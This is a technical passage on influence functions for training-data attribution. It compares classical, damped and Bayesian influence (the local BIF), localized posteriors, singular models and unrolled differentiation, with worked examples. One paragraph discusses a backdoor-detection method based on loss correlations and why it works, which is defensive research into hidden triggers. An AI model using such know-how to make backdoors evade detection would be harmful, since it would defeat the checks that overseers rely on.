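Suppose that observation y_i follows a bell curve of variance 1 around μ + λ_i. The parameter μ is common to all observations and has a flat prior, and each λ_i is a separate offset whose prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Let r_i be the distance of y_i from the mean of the observations, and count the prior on the offsets as a penalty in the training objective. For large n, the influence of example i on its own loss ½(y_i − μ − λ_i)² is then approximately

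- −r_i²/8 by the classical formula;
- −(r_i² + 1)/8 by the Bayesian one.

For a residual of 1, the Bayesian influence is twice the classical one, and the two do not converge as the dataset grows. The posterior of λ_i keeps a variance of about ½, so the loss never becomes linear over the width of the posterior.

Both slopes also predict the effect of removing an observation poorly. Both formulas give r_i/(2n) for the influence of example i on μ, but removing the observation moves μ by r_i/(n − 1), about twice as far, even when n is very large. This happens because the removal takes away all the information about λ_i. In a model with a fixed number of parameters, it would change only 1/n of the weight, and the slope would be nearly exact.

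Giordano and Broderick trace the problem to the second derivative of the posterior average with respect to the data weights, which is a third cumulant. With a fixed number of parameters, this derivative is of order 1/n². If the local parameters don't have a narrow posterior, it is typically of order 1/n, the same order as the first derivative. For a class of models with such parameters, they prove that the remainder of a closely related linear expansion doesn't vanish fast enough. The theorem evaluates the remainder at only one point of the expansion, so the inconsistency of the variance estimate remains a conjecture.

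The size of the error depends on how uncertain the local parameters are. In a simulation of animal counts at many sites, each with its own baseline, the estimate was too low when there was one count per site on average, and more data of the same kind didn't help. With ten counts per site, a small bias remained, and the method did about as well as the bootstrap. Luo and Ji found good agreement in multilevel models with one random effect per cluster, which the theorem also doesn't cover.

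A neural network can have more parameters than training examples, so a result proved for a fixed number of parameters as n grows may not hold for it. A separate difficulty is that its Hessian may not be invertible.

### The Fisher kernel and the total self-influence

Taking φ to be another example's loss gives the limit of the whole matrix W of loss covariances. Iba shows that, for a regular model with a weak prior,

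nW_ij → ∇l_iᵀ J⁻¹ ∇l_j.

The right-hand side is a modified Fisher kernel. A Fisher kernel measures the similarity of two examples by the inner product of their gradients, with an inverse matrix in between. The original kernel uses I⁻¹, while the one obtained from the covariance uses J⁻¹. The two kernels coincide in the limit if the model is correct but can differ considerably if it isn't. Iba derives the limit informally and leaves the rigorous proof to later work.

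Adding up the self-influences, which are the diagonal entries W_ii apart from their sign, gives

Σ_i W_ii → (1/n) Σ_i ∇l_iᵀ J⁻¹ ∇l_i = tr(I J⁻¹).

If the model is correct, I and J become equal and the trace is the number of parameters. A regular model with 20 parameters and 1,000 training examples therefore has an average self-influence of about −0.02. Similarly, the leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of parameters.

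For the ten coin tosses, the self-influences add up to −0.94, close to the −1 expected with one parameter. For observations 1, 2 and 6, they add up to −4.83, although that model also has one parameter. Its assumed variance of 1 is far too small for these data, which makes I larger than J. A total much larger in magnitude than the number of parameters can be a sign that the model fits badly.

Statisticians already used both sides of the limit to correct for overfitting. A model's loss is usually lower on its training data than on new data, and two criteria for comparing models estimate the difference. WAIC uses the sum of the posterior variances of the log-likelihoods, and Takeuchi's information criterion uses tr(I J⁻¹). The limit explains why the two estimates agree in large samples.

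In a model with d parameters, d of the eigenvalues of W approach those of J^(−1/2) I J^(−1/2), which all equal 1 if the model is correct, and the rest approach zero. Iba fitted a two-parameter distribution to the estimated ages at death of 59 women from ancient Egypt and found that two eigenvalues were large and the others were negligible.

The pattern was less clear in a cubic regression on 30 points. There were four non-zero eigenvalues for four parameters when the noise level was known. Estimating the noise level added a fifth parameter and gave five or six non-zero eigenvalues, but the cutoff was hard to place. Thirty observations may be too few for the limit to apply well.

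### Why the Bayesian influences don't cancel

Classical influences sum to zero because the gradient of the total loss L is zero at w*. Bayesian influences sum to −Cov(L, φ), which can be nonzero because the posterior also covers the points around w*, where L is higher. If φ tends to be higher there too, the covariance is positive.

The large-data expansion gives the size of the sum. Multiplying all the data weights by a factor c makes the posterior narrower and weakens the prior relative to the data. To leading order, the gap between E[φ] and φ(w*) becomes 1/c times as large. Its slope at c = 1 is minus the gap itself, so

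Σ_i BIF(i, φ) ≈ φ(w*) − E[φ].

The sum of the influences approximately equals φ at the trained parameters minus its posterior average. For the mean with φ = l_j, both quantities are exactly −1/(2n). For the coin, the difference is 0.6 − 0.583 = 0.017, and the true sum is 0.014.

This sum is of order 1/n, about the size of a single influence, whereas the sum of the influences' absolute values typically doesn't shrink with n. The influences therefore nearly cancel in large samples. Iba also finds that the sum vanishes in the limit if the prior stays fixed as the data grow. If the prior strengthens in step with the data, it keeps shifting the posterior away from w*, and the sum may not vanish.

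Subtracting the average influence from every score makes the scores sum to zero again without changing their ranking. With a fixed prior, this shifts each score by an amount of order 1/n², no larger than the other differences between the two formulas.

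## How a localized posterior gives the damped formula

The large-data argument requires an invertible Hessian, which a neural network usually lacks. Kreer and colleagues therefore multiply the likelihood by a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters w*. Under this localized posterior, the leading term of the covariance is the damped influence function.

### A posterior around one trained network

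The localized posterior is

p_γ(w) ∝ exp(−L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term gives more weight to parameters with low loss, and the second to parameters close to w*. The localization strength γ is the precision of the bell curve, or one over its variance. With γ = 10,000 and no data, each parameter would have a standard deviation of 0.01. The local BIF is the negative covariance of l_i and φ under the localized posterior.

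The bell curve replaces the prior, although its centre, w*, comes from the data. The covariance identity still holds as long as w* stays fixed while v_i changes. The local BIF is therefore the rate at which the average of φ changes as example i gains weight, with w* held fixed.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced this distribution for a different purpose, to estimate the coefficient in its title. That coefficient measures a network's effective complexity by how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters near w* shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss decreases. The theory requires a posterior confined to a small ball around w*, which is hard to sample from, so the paper uses the bell curve as a softer substitute.

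### The damped formula as the leading term

Suppose that w* is a stationary point of the total loss, and write u = w − w*. Near w*, the loss and the penalty add up to approximately

L(w*) + ½ uᵀHu + (γ/2) uᵀu = L(w*) + ½ uᵀ(H + γI)u.

The localized posterior is then roughly a Gaussian centred at w* with precision H + γI, so its covariance is (H + γI)⁻¹. Replacing l_i and φ by their linear parts, as in the regular case, gives

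BIF_γ(i, φ) ≈ −∇φᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇l_i.

Since H + γI equals n(H/n + (γ/n)I), this is the damped influence function with λ = γ/n.

The penalty in the exponent is the same proximal penalty that damping implies. When an example's weight changes, the peak of the localized posterior moves to the new minimum of the penalized loss. The damped influence function is therefore the rate at which the value of φ at the peak changes with that weight, and the local BIF is the rate at which the average of φ over the whole distribution changes.

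For the mean of n observations, the localized posterior is exactly Gaussian with variance 1/(n + γ), and the local BIF is

−r_i r_j/(n + γ) − 1/(2(n + γ)²).

With n = γ = 10 and residuals of 1 and 2, the damped influence is −0.1 and the local BIF is −0.10125. Without localization, the two values were −0.2 and −0.205. Localization halves the classical influence but divides the difference between the two values by four, so the relative gap falls from 2.5% to 1.25%.

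### How γ has to grow with the data

If γ stays at 10 while the data grow from 10 observations to 1,000, λ falls from 1 to 0.01. Kreer and colleagues accordingly describe the leading term as a damped influence function with a "vanishing" damping factor. In a regular model, a fixed γ therefore leads back to the undamped classical formula. (In a direction with no curvature, only γ limits the spread, however large n is.)

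γ has to grow in proportion to n to keep the damping in the limit. The Gaussian is used here to keep the distribution near one network, so it can tighten as data accumulate, though few statisticians would let a prior do so. If γ = λn and H has no negative eigenvalues, the precision is at least λn in every direction. The distribution then narrows as n grows, even where the loss is flat, and for smooth losses the corrections shrink faster than the leading term. In the mean example with λ held at 1, the relative gap falls from 1.25% at ten observations to 0.0125% at a thousand.

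This limit doesn't require a regular model, but w* must be the global minimum of the penalized loss. Suppose that the mean loss is 0.10 at w* and 0.01 at another solution a distance of 3 away. With λ = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.045 at the other solution, for a total of 0.055, which is still below the 0.10 at w*. With 1,000 examples, the density at the other solution is e⁴⁵ times the density at w*, so the covariance would describe the other solution. With λ above 0.02, w* would have the lower penalized loss.

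In practice, a sampler starts at w* and may never reach a distant solution, but some samplers do. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) lists escape to better optima as one way sampling can fail, and attributes it to a localization term that is too small.

### What the inverse temperature changes

With an inverse temperature β, the exponent becomes −βL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², and the precision of the Gaussian is

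βH + γI = nβ (H/n + (γ/(nβ)) I).

The damping strength is now λ = γ/(nβ). Lowering β gives the data less weight relative to the bell curve, which increases the damping.

The size of the score changes too. To leading order,

−Cov(l_i, φ) ≈ IF_λ(i, φ)/β.

The extra factor of β arises because v_i now multiplies βl_i in the exponent, so the derivative of the posterior average is −β Cov(l_i, φ). Kreer and colleagues' published algorithm returns the covariance without this β. Omitting it doesn't affect rankings or correlations, but it is needed to predict the size of a change in loss. In their retraining test on an image classifier, n was 47,500 and nβ was 200, so β was about 0.004 and the raw covariance was about 240 times the slope per unit of data weight.

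Lowering β can weaken the damped influence while strengthening the raw score. In the mean example with n = γ = 10, lowering β from 1 to ½ raises λ from 1 to 2. The damped influence changes from −0.1 to −0.067, and the leading term of the raw score changes from −0.1 to −0.133.

Apart from this overall scale, the leading term depends on γ and β only through their ratio. Multiplying both by ten leaves λ unchanged but narrows the distribution, which in the mean example reduces the relative gap from 1.25% to 0.125%. The damped formula is therefore also the limit as γ and β grow in proportion while the data set stays the same size. For a neural network, one can sample at two widths with the same γ/(nβ) and check whether the rankings differ by more than the sampling noise. If they do, terms beyond the damped formula are affecting the scores.

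One experiment suggests that the width may matter separately from the ratio of γ to nβ. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses loss correlations under a localized posterior to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. In a sweep with γ from 10 to 100,000 and nβ from 10 to 10,000, all variants of the method did well once γ exceeded 1,000. If only the ratio mattered, this threshold should have moved with nβ. But sampling is also harder when γ is small, so the threshold could be due to poor sampling rather than the higher-order terms.

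### The damping that published settings imply

Each step of the sampler multiplies the gradient of the mean loss by nβ, so we can calculate the implied damping, γ/(nβ), without knowing n. Kreer and colleagues list γ and nβ for their experiments but not this ratio, so we calculated it for the last column.

| Experiment | γ | nβ | γ/(nβ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, ImageNet | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
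| Language model, main run | 7,000 | 2,000 | 3.5 |
| Scaling across language models | 300 | 30 | 10 |
| Retraining, ResNet-9 | 10,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Retraining, language model | 50,000 | 800 | 62.5 |

These values are thousands of times larger than the 0.001 that Bae and colleagues used for most of their networks. In the ResNet-9 test, Kreer and colleagues compared the local BIF with a classical estimate whose damping was set to 0.00000001. They describe the local BIF as a generalization of the damped influence function, but the two estimates in that test had very different damping.

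The effect of λ = 50 depends on the network's curvatures. A direction in which the mean loss has curvature 50 keeps half of its undamped contribution, and one with curvature 1 keeps 2%. Few directions can have curvature above 50 unless the total curvature is very large. If the eigenvalues of H/n are non-negative and add up to 10,000, at most 200 of them can exceed 50, however many parameters the network has.

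If most curvatures are well below λ, the local BIF would rank examples much as plain gradient similarity does, with less weight on a few steep directions. Reducing that weight could still change many scores, because the gradients may lie mostly in those directions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* examined a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the full Hessian. The top 127 eigenvectors accounted for 90% of the total curvature, and the top 208 accounted for 90% of the squared gradient length for normal images.

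That work's settings imply even stronger damping, with λ = 100 for its main image experiments and 5,000 for its language models. Its theory explains detection partly by the extra weight that the localized posterior gives to flat directions, where backdoors tend to lie. But a flat direction gets only 10% more weight than one with curvature 10 at λ = 100, and only 0.2% more at λ = 5,000. Unless the curvatures are very large, the method probably works mainly because normal and backdoored inputs have gradients in different directions, which a plain dot product would also detect.

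Researchers who estimate the local learning coefficient often localize far more weakly. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports γ = 0.01 and nβ = 30, which implies a λ of about 0.0003. Lau and colleagues used β = 1/log n and γ = 1 for an image classifier trained on 50,000 images, which implies a λ of about 0.0002. They recommend a γ between 1 and 10 in difficult cases, and warn that an overly strong bell curve can overwhelm the signal from the loss. However, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) localized much more strongly, with γ = 200 and nβ = 1,000, or λ = 0.2.

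The learning coefficient also offers a way to judge how strong a given λ is. Its estimate is nβ times the average rise in mean loss above its value at w*, over draws from the localized posterior. Under the Gaussian approximation, this equals

½ Σ_k h_k/(h_k + λ),

where the h_k are the eigenvalues of H/n. Each term of the sum is the factor by which damping multiplies one direction's contribution. Twice the estimate is therefore an effective count of the directions that damping leaves alone. If a network with two million parameters gave an estimate of 50, the factors would add up to only 100, a sign that damping had suppressed nearly all of the directions. The draws used for the covariance already contain most of the information needed.

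Such a count applies only to the settings that produced it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the coefficient of one trained model under different sampler settings, and the results varied by orders of magnitude. The formula predicts some dependence on γ, but the estimates also depended on the step size, which suggests sampling error.

### Negative curvature

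Like the damped formula, the Gaussian approximation requires λ to exceed the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue of H/n, so that its precision matrix is positive definite. But if the losses are never negative, the localized posterior itself exists for every positive γ, so the covariance can be well defined even where the damped formula is meaningless.

For example, the mean loss ¼(w² − 1)² of a single parameter w has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0, where the curvature is −1. Let w* be this maximum, which is a stationary point. With λ = 2, the penalty outweighs the negative curvature, and the posterior has one peak at 0 with a variance of about 1/n. With λ = ½, the Gaussian formula gives a variance of −2/n, which is impossible. The actual posterior has two peaks near −0.71 and 0.71, and its variance stays close to ½ however large n is.

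This departure from the damped formula can itself be of interest. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, study how influence changes as a network learns in stages. They divide the covariance into the average of the covariances within each peak and a part that comes from differences between the peaks. For two peaks with probabilities p and 1 − p, the second part is p(1 − p) times the product of the two examples' differences in average loss between the peaks. This part is largest when the posterior is evenly split, so they expect influence to spike as a network passes from one stage to the next.

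### Checkpoints where training hasn't finished

Kreer and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both count it as an advantage that the local BIF is defined at any checkpoint, not only at a minimum. They are right about the definition, which needs only the losses and a centre for the bell curve. But Kreer and colleagues assume a local minimum when they derive the link to the damped formula.

Suppose that the total loss still has a gradient g at the checkpoint w_s. The exponent then has a linear term, and the centre of the Gaussian moves from w_s to approximately

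w_s − (H + γI)⁻¹ g.

The slope of the loss shifts the distribution towards parameters with lower loss until the penalty balances it. The precision is unchanged at this order, but the gradients of l_i and φ must be taken at the new centre.

Suppose training on the observations 1, 2 and 6 stopped at w = 2 instead of reaching the minimum at 3. The total gradient at w = 2 is −3 and the curvature is 3, so with γ = 3 the posterior is centred at 2.5. The damped formula, evaluated at the checkpoint, gives an influence of 0.667 for observation 6 on observation 1, while the local BIF is 0.861. Almost all of the difference comes from the drift of the centre from 2 to 2.5, since the correction for the width of the distribution is only 0.014.

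More data doesn't remove the drift. With a thousand copies of each observation and γ still at 3, the centre moves to 2.999, and the supposedly local distribution surrounds the fully trained model. If γ grows to 3,000 in proportion to the data, the centre stays at 2.5, and the local BIF approaches the damped influence for the model that further training would reach under the penalty. The extra training affects this score only by changing the point at which the slope is taken, whereas leave-one-out retraining includes the effect of the extra training itself.

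A strong bell curve limits the drift but also makes the damping heavy. In the example with three observations, keeping the centre within 0.01 of the checkpoint requires a γ of about 300, which implies λ = 100. This may be one reason large values of γ work well in practice.

The drift can show up in the sampled losses. In the example with γ = 3, the total loss is 8.5 at the checkpoint but averages about 7.6 over the posterior. If the checkpoint were a true minimum, the average would have to be higher than the loss there. Lau and colleagues therefore attribute negative estimates of the learning coefficient to a checkpoint that is not near a minimum, or to a sampler that has moved to lower loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* describes this problem as one where the sampler trains the model, and associates it with weak localization, a high nβ and a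 small step size. With strong localization and a low nβ, however, the change in loss was so small that noise dominated it.

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) avoids the drift, because its divergences D_k make the checkpoint an exact minimum. They can also replace the losses in a posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−Σ_k D_k(w, w_s) − (γ/2) ‖w − w_s‖²).

If the losses are convex in the network's output, this distribution peaks at w_s, and its precision there is nG + γI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The covariance of the original losses l_i and φ then has the damped Gauss-Newton influence as its leading term. In the example, this covariance gives 0.653, close to the damped formula's 0.667.

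*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) applied this idea to the learning coefficient, not to influence. To track networks during training, it replaced the true targets with each checkpoint's own outputs before sampling, which made the checkpoint a global minimum. For squared error, this is the same as using the Bregman divergence. Kreer and colleagues and Lee and colleagues sample with the ordinary training loss, so their scores and the PBRF measure different things at a checkpoint taken before training finishes.

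At an early checkpoint, the optimizer may not yet have used example i. Lee and colleagues propose setting the weight of such an example to 0 and taking the derivative there. The covariance identity still holds under a posterior that leaves the example out. The score then describes the effect of adding the example rather than reweighting it.

Lee and colleagues tested the local BIF at unfinished checkpoints on a two-layer linear network that learned the attributes of eight objects. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds. Extra weight on the dog at first improved the network's performance on the sparrow and later worsened it, and retraining without the dog showed a similar reversal. The BIF generally matched retraining best at high γ and small step sizes, while β mattered less. We would expect this if drift were a problem, although a high γ also makes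 sampling easier. Lee and colleagues displayed the settings with the highest correlation, so some of the agreement comes from that choice.

The damped classical formula also reproduced the reversals. Lee and colleagues computed it at each checkpoint with damping between 0.001 and 10 times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. Any multiple above 1 makes the damped Hessian positive definite, so the classical approach can also be used before training has finished. In a separate experiment, they removed examples only during short periods of training. Removal had the largest effect when it coincided with the peak in the local BIF, which is better evidence that the scores describe a particular stage of training.

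## Flat directions, where the reduction can fail

Reducing a loss covariance to the classical or damped formula assumes that each loss is nearly linear over the region the posterior covers. At a minimum where every example's gradient is zero, the losses have no linear term, so the damped formula gives an influence of exactly zero, even though the covariance can be as large as an ordinary influence.

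### Why neural networks are singular

Any model that isn't regular is singular. Models with hidden layers or hidden variables, including neural networks, are generally singular, according to Watanabe's *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010).

A single hidden unit can make a model singular. Suppose the unit adds b tanh(cx) to the network's output, where x is the input and tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve through zero. If the task doesn't need this unit, the best settings are those where it adds nothing, which means b = 0 or c = 0, with the other parameter free. These settings form two lines that cross at b = c = 0.

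Most points on these lines cause little trouble. At b = 0 and c = 1, for example, changing c alone leaves every loss unchanged, and the expected loss has ordinary curvature in b. But where the lines cross, the expected loss has no curvature in any direction. It rises only when both weights change, roughly in proportion to (bc)².

The curvature in a flat direction is zero, and multiplying it by n still gives zero, so the Laplace approximation would have infinite variance there no matter how much data there is. The actual posterior does narrow in that direction as n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n, and it isn't a bell curve. Kreer and colleagues describe the Laplace approximation as invalid for neural networks and derive the classical formula from it only as an idealized case.

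### A minimum with no curvature

The failure already occurs in a model with one parameter. Suppose that the model predicts w² for every observation, so that

l_i(w) = ½ (y_i − w²)²,

and that the observations y_i add up to zero. Expanding the squares gives the total loss

L(w) = ½ Σ y_i² − w² Σ y_i + ½ n w⁴ = constant + ½ n w⁴.

The loss has its only minimum at w* = 0. At that point, each example's gradient, −2w(y_i − w²), is zero. Each example's second derivative is −2y_i, and these add up to zero, so H = 0. The damped influence of example i on example j is therefore 0 × 1/(nλ) × 0 = 0 for every positive λ, and the undamped formula gives 0/0.

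With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−n w⁴/2). Substituting w = s/n^(1/4) gives exp(−s⁴/2), which doesn't depend on n, so the posterior's width shrinks as n^(−1/4). In a regular model, it shrinks as n^(−1/2). With 10,000 observations, these factors are 0.1 and 0.01.

Up to a constant, the loss on example i is −y_i w² + ½ w⁴. The covariance of two losses is therefore

Cov(l_i, l_j) = y_i y_j Var(w²) − ½ (y_i + y_j) Cov(w², w⁴) + ¼ Var(w⁴).

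To find the moments, note that s⁴/2 follows a gamma distribution with shape ¼. This gives E[s⁴] = ½ and E[s²] = √2 Γ(¾)/Γ(¼) ≈ 0.478, where Γ is the gamma function. The variance of s² is then 0.5 − 0.478² ≈ 0.272. Since w² = s²/√n, the first term is about 0.27 y_i y_j/n. The second is of order n^(−3/2) and the third of order 1/n², so for large n

BIF(i, l_j) ≈ −0.27 y_i y_j/n.

In the earlier model of a mean, the influence was −r_i r_j/n. The two have the same form and shrink at the same rate, but the damped formula gives zero here.

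### What refitting would do

If the weight of example i rises by δ, the total loss becomes a constant minus δ y_i w² plus ½ (n + δ) w⁴. If δ y_i is positive, the minimum moves to w² = δ y_i/(n + δ). If it is negative, the minimum stays at w = 0, since w² can't be negative. At δ = 0, the slope of the loss on example j with respect to δ is therefore −y_i y_j/n on the side where δ y_i is positive and 0 on the other. On the first side, w moves roughly in proportion to √|δ|, which has an infinite slope at δ = 0, so the implicit function theorem doesn't apply.

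Removing a positive observation therefore has no effect on the minimum, as the damped formula predicts. Removing a negative one moves the minimum to w² = −y_i/(n − 1), but the formula still predicts no change. The posterior average has no kink, and its slope of −0.27 y_i y_j/n lies between the two one-sided slopes.

It might seem that the example depends on the observations adding up to exactly zero. Let z = Σ y_i/√n. The posterior of s is then proportional to exp(z s² − s⁴/2), which still doesn't depend on n, and the Bayesian influence depends on z as follows:

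| z | Undamped classical influence, in units of −y_i y_j/n | Bayesian influence, same units |
|---|---|---|
| Far below 0 | 0 | Near 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0 | Undefined | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Far above 0 | 1 | Near 1 |

If the true w is zero and the noise has variance 1, z lies between −1 and 1 in about two thirds of data sets, whatever their size, so the disagreement is typical in this case. If the true w is not zero, z grows with √n and the undamped and Bayesian estimates converge. With a fixed λ, the ratio of the damped influence to the undamped one at z = 1 tends to zero as n grows, because the curvature of the mean loss there is 4/√n.

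### Localizing the posterior

Localization adds (γ/2)w² to the loss term in the exponent. In terms of s, this is γs²/(2√n). If γ is fixed, it vanishes as n grows, so the limit doesn't change. With γ = 10 and 10,000 observations, it is only 0.05s², and the factor drops from 0.27 to 0.26.

The Gaussian approximation behind the damped formula is poor here. With H = 0, it gives w a variance of 1/γ. The square of a mean-zero Gaussian variable with variance s has variance 2s², so the loss covariance would be about 2 y_i y_j/γ², or 0.02 y_i y_j in this case. The actual value is about 0.000026 y_i y_j, more than 700 times smaller. Adding the curvature term to the damped formula would make the estimate much worse than leaving it at zero.

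If γ grows in proportion to n, as the earlier limit requires, the approximation becomes accurate. With γ = cn, the posterior is close to a Gaussian with variance 1/(cn). The quartic term ½ n w⁴ is then of order 1/(c²n) and drops out. The covariance falls to about

2 y_i y_j/(cn)².

This is of order 1/n², so the damped formula's value of zero is again correct to leading order. The penalized minimum also stays at w = 0 under any small reweighting. The two estimates agree because the penalty suppresses the effect that had made them differ.

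The regime changes when γ is of order √n. Adding the penalty is equivalent to lowering z by γ/(2√n), or by γ/(2√(nβ)) with an inverse temperature β. This shift is about 350 for the settings in Kreer and colleagues' ResNet-9 retraining test and about 78 for those in their main language-model run. In this example, both shifts are far inside the region where the damped formula holds. Lau and colleagues' settings for their image classifier give a shift below 0.01, which would leave the quartic behaviour almost unchanged.

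These numbers depend on how steeply the loss rises in a flat direction. If the quartic term were κ times as large, the shift would be √κ times smaller. For the ResNet-9 settings, the shift would fall to 1 if κ were about 125,000. The published scores therefore seem unlikely to reflect much of this kind of flatness, although nobody has measured κ for that network.

### Self-influences in singular models

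Singular learning theory describes how posteriors behave when the Hessian argument fails. Watanabe developed it using a theorem from algebraic geometry, by which a change of coordinates can put the loss in a simple standard form even near a crossing like the one above. The theory gives limits for several posterior averages, including the sum of the self-influences.

Apart from its sign, that sum is WAIC's overfitting penalty. In a correctly specified regular model, the penalty approaches the number of parameters. Plummer notes that observations with more influence contribute more to it. Watanabe shows that in singular models the penalty's average over data sets approaches 2ν, where ν is a constant called the singular fluctuation. The expected gap between the loss on new data and on training data is then about 2ν/n.

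In the quartic example with noise of variance 1, the penalty is about 0.27 when the observations add up to zero. Its average over data sets generated with a true w of zero is 2ν ≈ 0.35. A regular model with one parameter would have a penalty of 1.

The first exact values of ν for singular models came from Yamada and Watanabe (2011), in *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases*. One of their models predicts

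a x² + b tanh(cx)

and has three parameters. If the true output is zero, b and c matter only through their product near the crossing. The model then behaves as if it had two parameters, a and bc, and the penalty approaches 2. A larger example with eight parameters, combined in four pairs, has a penalty of 4.

The classical formula doesn't reproduce the 2 because it leaves out the hidden unit's entire contribution. At a = b = c = 0, only the gradient with respect to a can be nonzero, so with little damping the classical self-influences add up to about −1.

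Small changes to a model can make ν much harder to find. For example, replacing ax² with ax takes the model outside the class that Yamada and Watanabe solved, because for small c the hidden unit is nearly linear and overlaps with the ax term. Unlike the parameter count, ν can also change with β.

Watanabe's result on Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation bears more directly on removing data. This procedure removes each example in turn and measures the loss on it under the posterior given the remaining examples. Watanabe proves that at β = 1, the average of these losses differs from WAIC by at most order 1/n², even in singular models. The self-influences therefore predict how removing an example changes its own loss, on average, without needing an invertible Hessian.

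The effect of removing a single example is harder to predict in singular models. Watanabe bounds the average third cumulant of an example's loss at order n^(−3/2), whereas in a regular model it is of order 1/n². In the quartic example, it is of order n^(−3/2). With 100 observations, if we use the slope to predict how removing an observation equal to 1 changes the average of w², the error is about 4%. This error shrinks as 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n rate in the model of a mean.

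These theorems concern sums over the training set, but influence scores concern pairs of examples. Iba points out that Watanabe's expansions rarely change more than one data weight at a time, and Iba's own results for the whole covariance matrix assume a regular model. The theory also requires a bounded parameter space and analytic log-likelihoods. If a singular model can't represent the true distribution exactly, an additional condition may fail, and Watanabe lists ν as unknown in this case, which probably includes most practical neural networks.

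### Following the training run

Unrolled differentiation handles flat directions by differentiating the training process instead of the minimum. It tracks how each training step would have changed if example i had been weighted slightly more. It needs neither a unique minimum nor a converged model, and it can account for the learning-rate schedule and when the example appeared in training (*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, 2024).

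For gradient descent on the mean loss with step size η, let r_t be the derivative of the parameters after t steps with respect to v_i. Differentiating one step gives

r_{t+1} = r_t − (η/n) (H_t r_t + ∇l_i(w_t)),

where H_t is the Hessian of the total loss at w_t. In a curved direction, r_t settles where the two terms in the bracket cancel, and this gives the classical formula. In a direction with neither curvature nor gradient, nothing changes r_t any more, so it keeps whatever value it acquired earlier in training.

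Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, turn this into a theorem about stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step. If the run converges to a local minimum, then under their conditions r_t approaches

−H⁺ ∇l_i(w*) + a part in the directions where H has no curvature.

H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. When the gradient has no component in the flat directions, using H⁺ gives the same result as letting the damping go to zero. The theorem doesn't determine the second part, which depends on the history of the run and may not converge.

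This is the main reply to the objection that influence functions make no sense for neural networks. The usual derivation assumes a unique minimum, but the formula can be justified even when the loss has many minima, which may form whole valleys. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tested the result on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. Late in training, the correlation between the changes predicted by influence functions and by unrolled differentiation reached about 0.9. The gradients of the predictions had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so the undetermined part hardly affected the predictions.

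The theorem still requires that example i's gradient have no component in the flat directions, that gradient descent approach the minimum fast enough, and that the nonzero eigenvalues stay above some fixed positive value across the whole set of minima. The spare hidden unit violates the last condition. Along the line b = 0, the curvature in the b direction is roughly proportional to c² when c is small, so it shrinks to zero towards the crossing. A run that ends far from the crossing would probably still behave as the theorem describes.

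The quartic example violates the condition on speed. With very small steps, w falls towards zero only as 1/(2√t), where t is the training time. The derivative r grows without limit as y_i √t/(2n), while the gradient of the loss on j shrinks as −y_j/√t. Their product, the influence on that loss, approaches −½ y_i y_j/n, but the pseudo-inverse formula at w = 0 gives zero.

The undamped formula gives yet another answer if training stops just short of the minimum. At a small nonzero w, the two gradients multiply to about 4 y_i y_j w² and the Hessian is 6n w². The w² cancels, leaving −⅔ y_i y_j/n however close w is to zero. For the same data, the estimates are therefore:

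| Estimate | Influence of i on j, in units of y_i y_j/n |
|---|---|
| Damped or pseudo-inverse formula at w = 0 | 0 |
| Undamped formula at a small nonzero w | −0.67 |
| Unrolled differentiation, long run | −0.50 |
| Posterior average, no localization | −0.27 |
| Refitting to the exact minimum | −1 or 0, depending on the sign of the change |

All the nonzero estimates rank training examples identically here, so they would correlate perfectly even though their sizes differ. A high correlation like the one in the concrete test therefore can't rule out this kind of failure. In a model with a single parameter, the difference in size matters less because the ranking stays the same, but in a network with many directions, the size of each direction's contribution affects the ranking.

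### The case for each treatment

The strongest argument for damping is that it solves the penalized problem with little computation, and in the quartic example its answer to that problem, zero, is exactly right. But a user who wants to predict the effect of retraining gets the same zero, and nothing in the output shows that the prediction is missing something.

Posterior averaging works where the minimum has a kink or where there is no single minimum. It also averages losses rather than parameters, which matters because the average of several good parameter settings can be a bad one. Kreer and colleagues therefore present the local BIF as a natural choice for singular models, but they acknowledge that sampling from such a posterior is notoriously difficult and that the definition depends on γ and β, which cannot be chosen rigorously. In the quartic example, changing γ alone can change the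 result from −0.27 y_i y_j/n to almost zero.

Unrolled differentiation is closest to what a developer does, and its −½ in the example comes from the optimizer's actual path. But a naive implementation needs a lot of compute and memory for long runs, because it repeatedly computes and stores Hessians. The pseudo-inverse formula avoids this but requires the theorem's conditions to hold.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the target itself should be the distribution of models produced by random starting points and batches. In one regression task, removing a certain training point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more across retrained models. A method that predicts only averages, such as the BIF, would miss this increase in variability.

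A second theorem by Mlodozeniec and colleagues concerns a posterior with a very large β, which concentrates on the global minima. Among smooth shifts of the draws, moving each draw by its own influence function gives the best approximation to the reweighted posterior for small changes in weight. The minima can form a valley, but example i must have the same loss at all of them. This excludes the earlier case of two narrow peaks with different losses.

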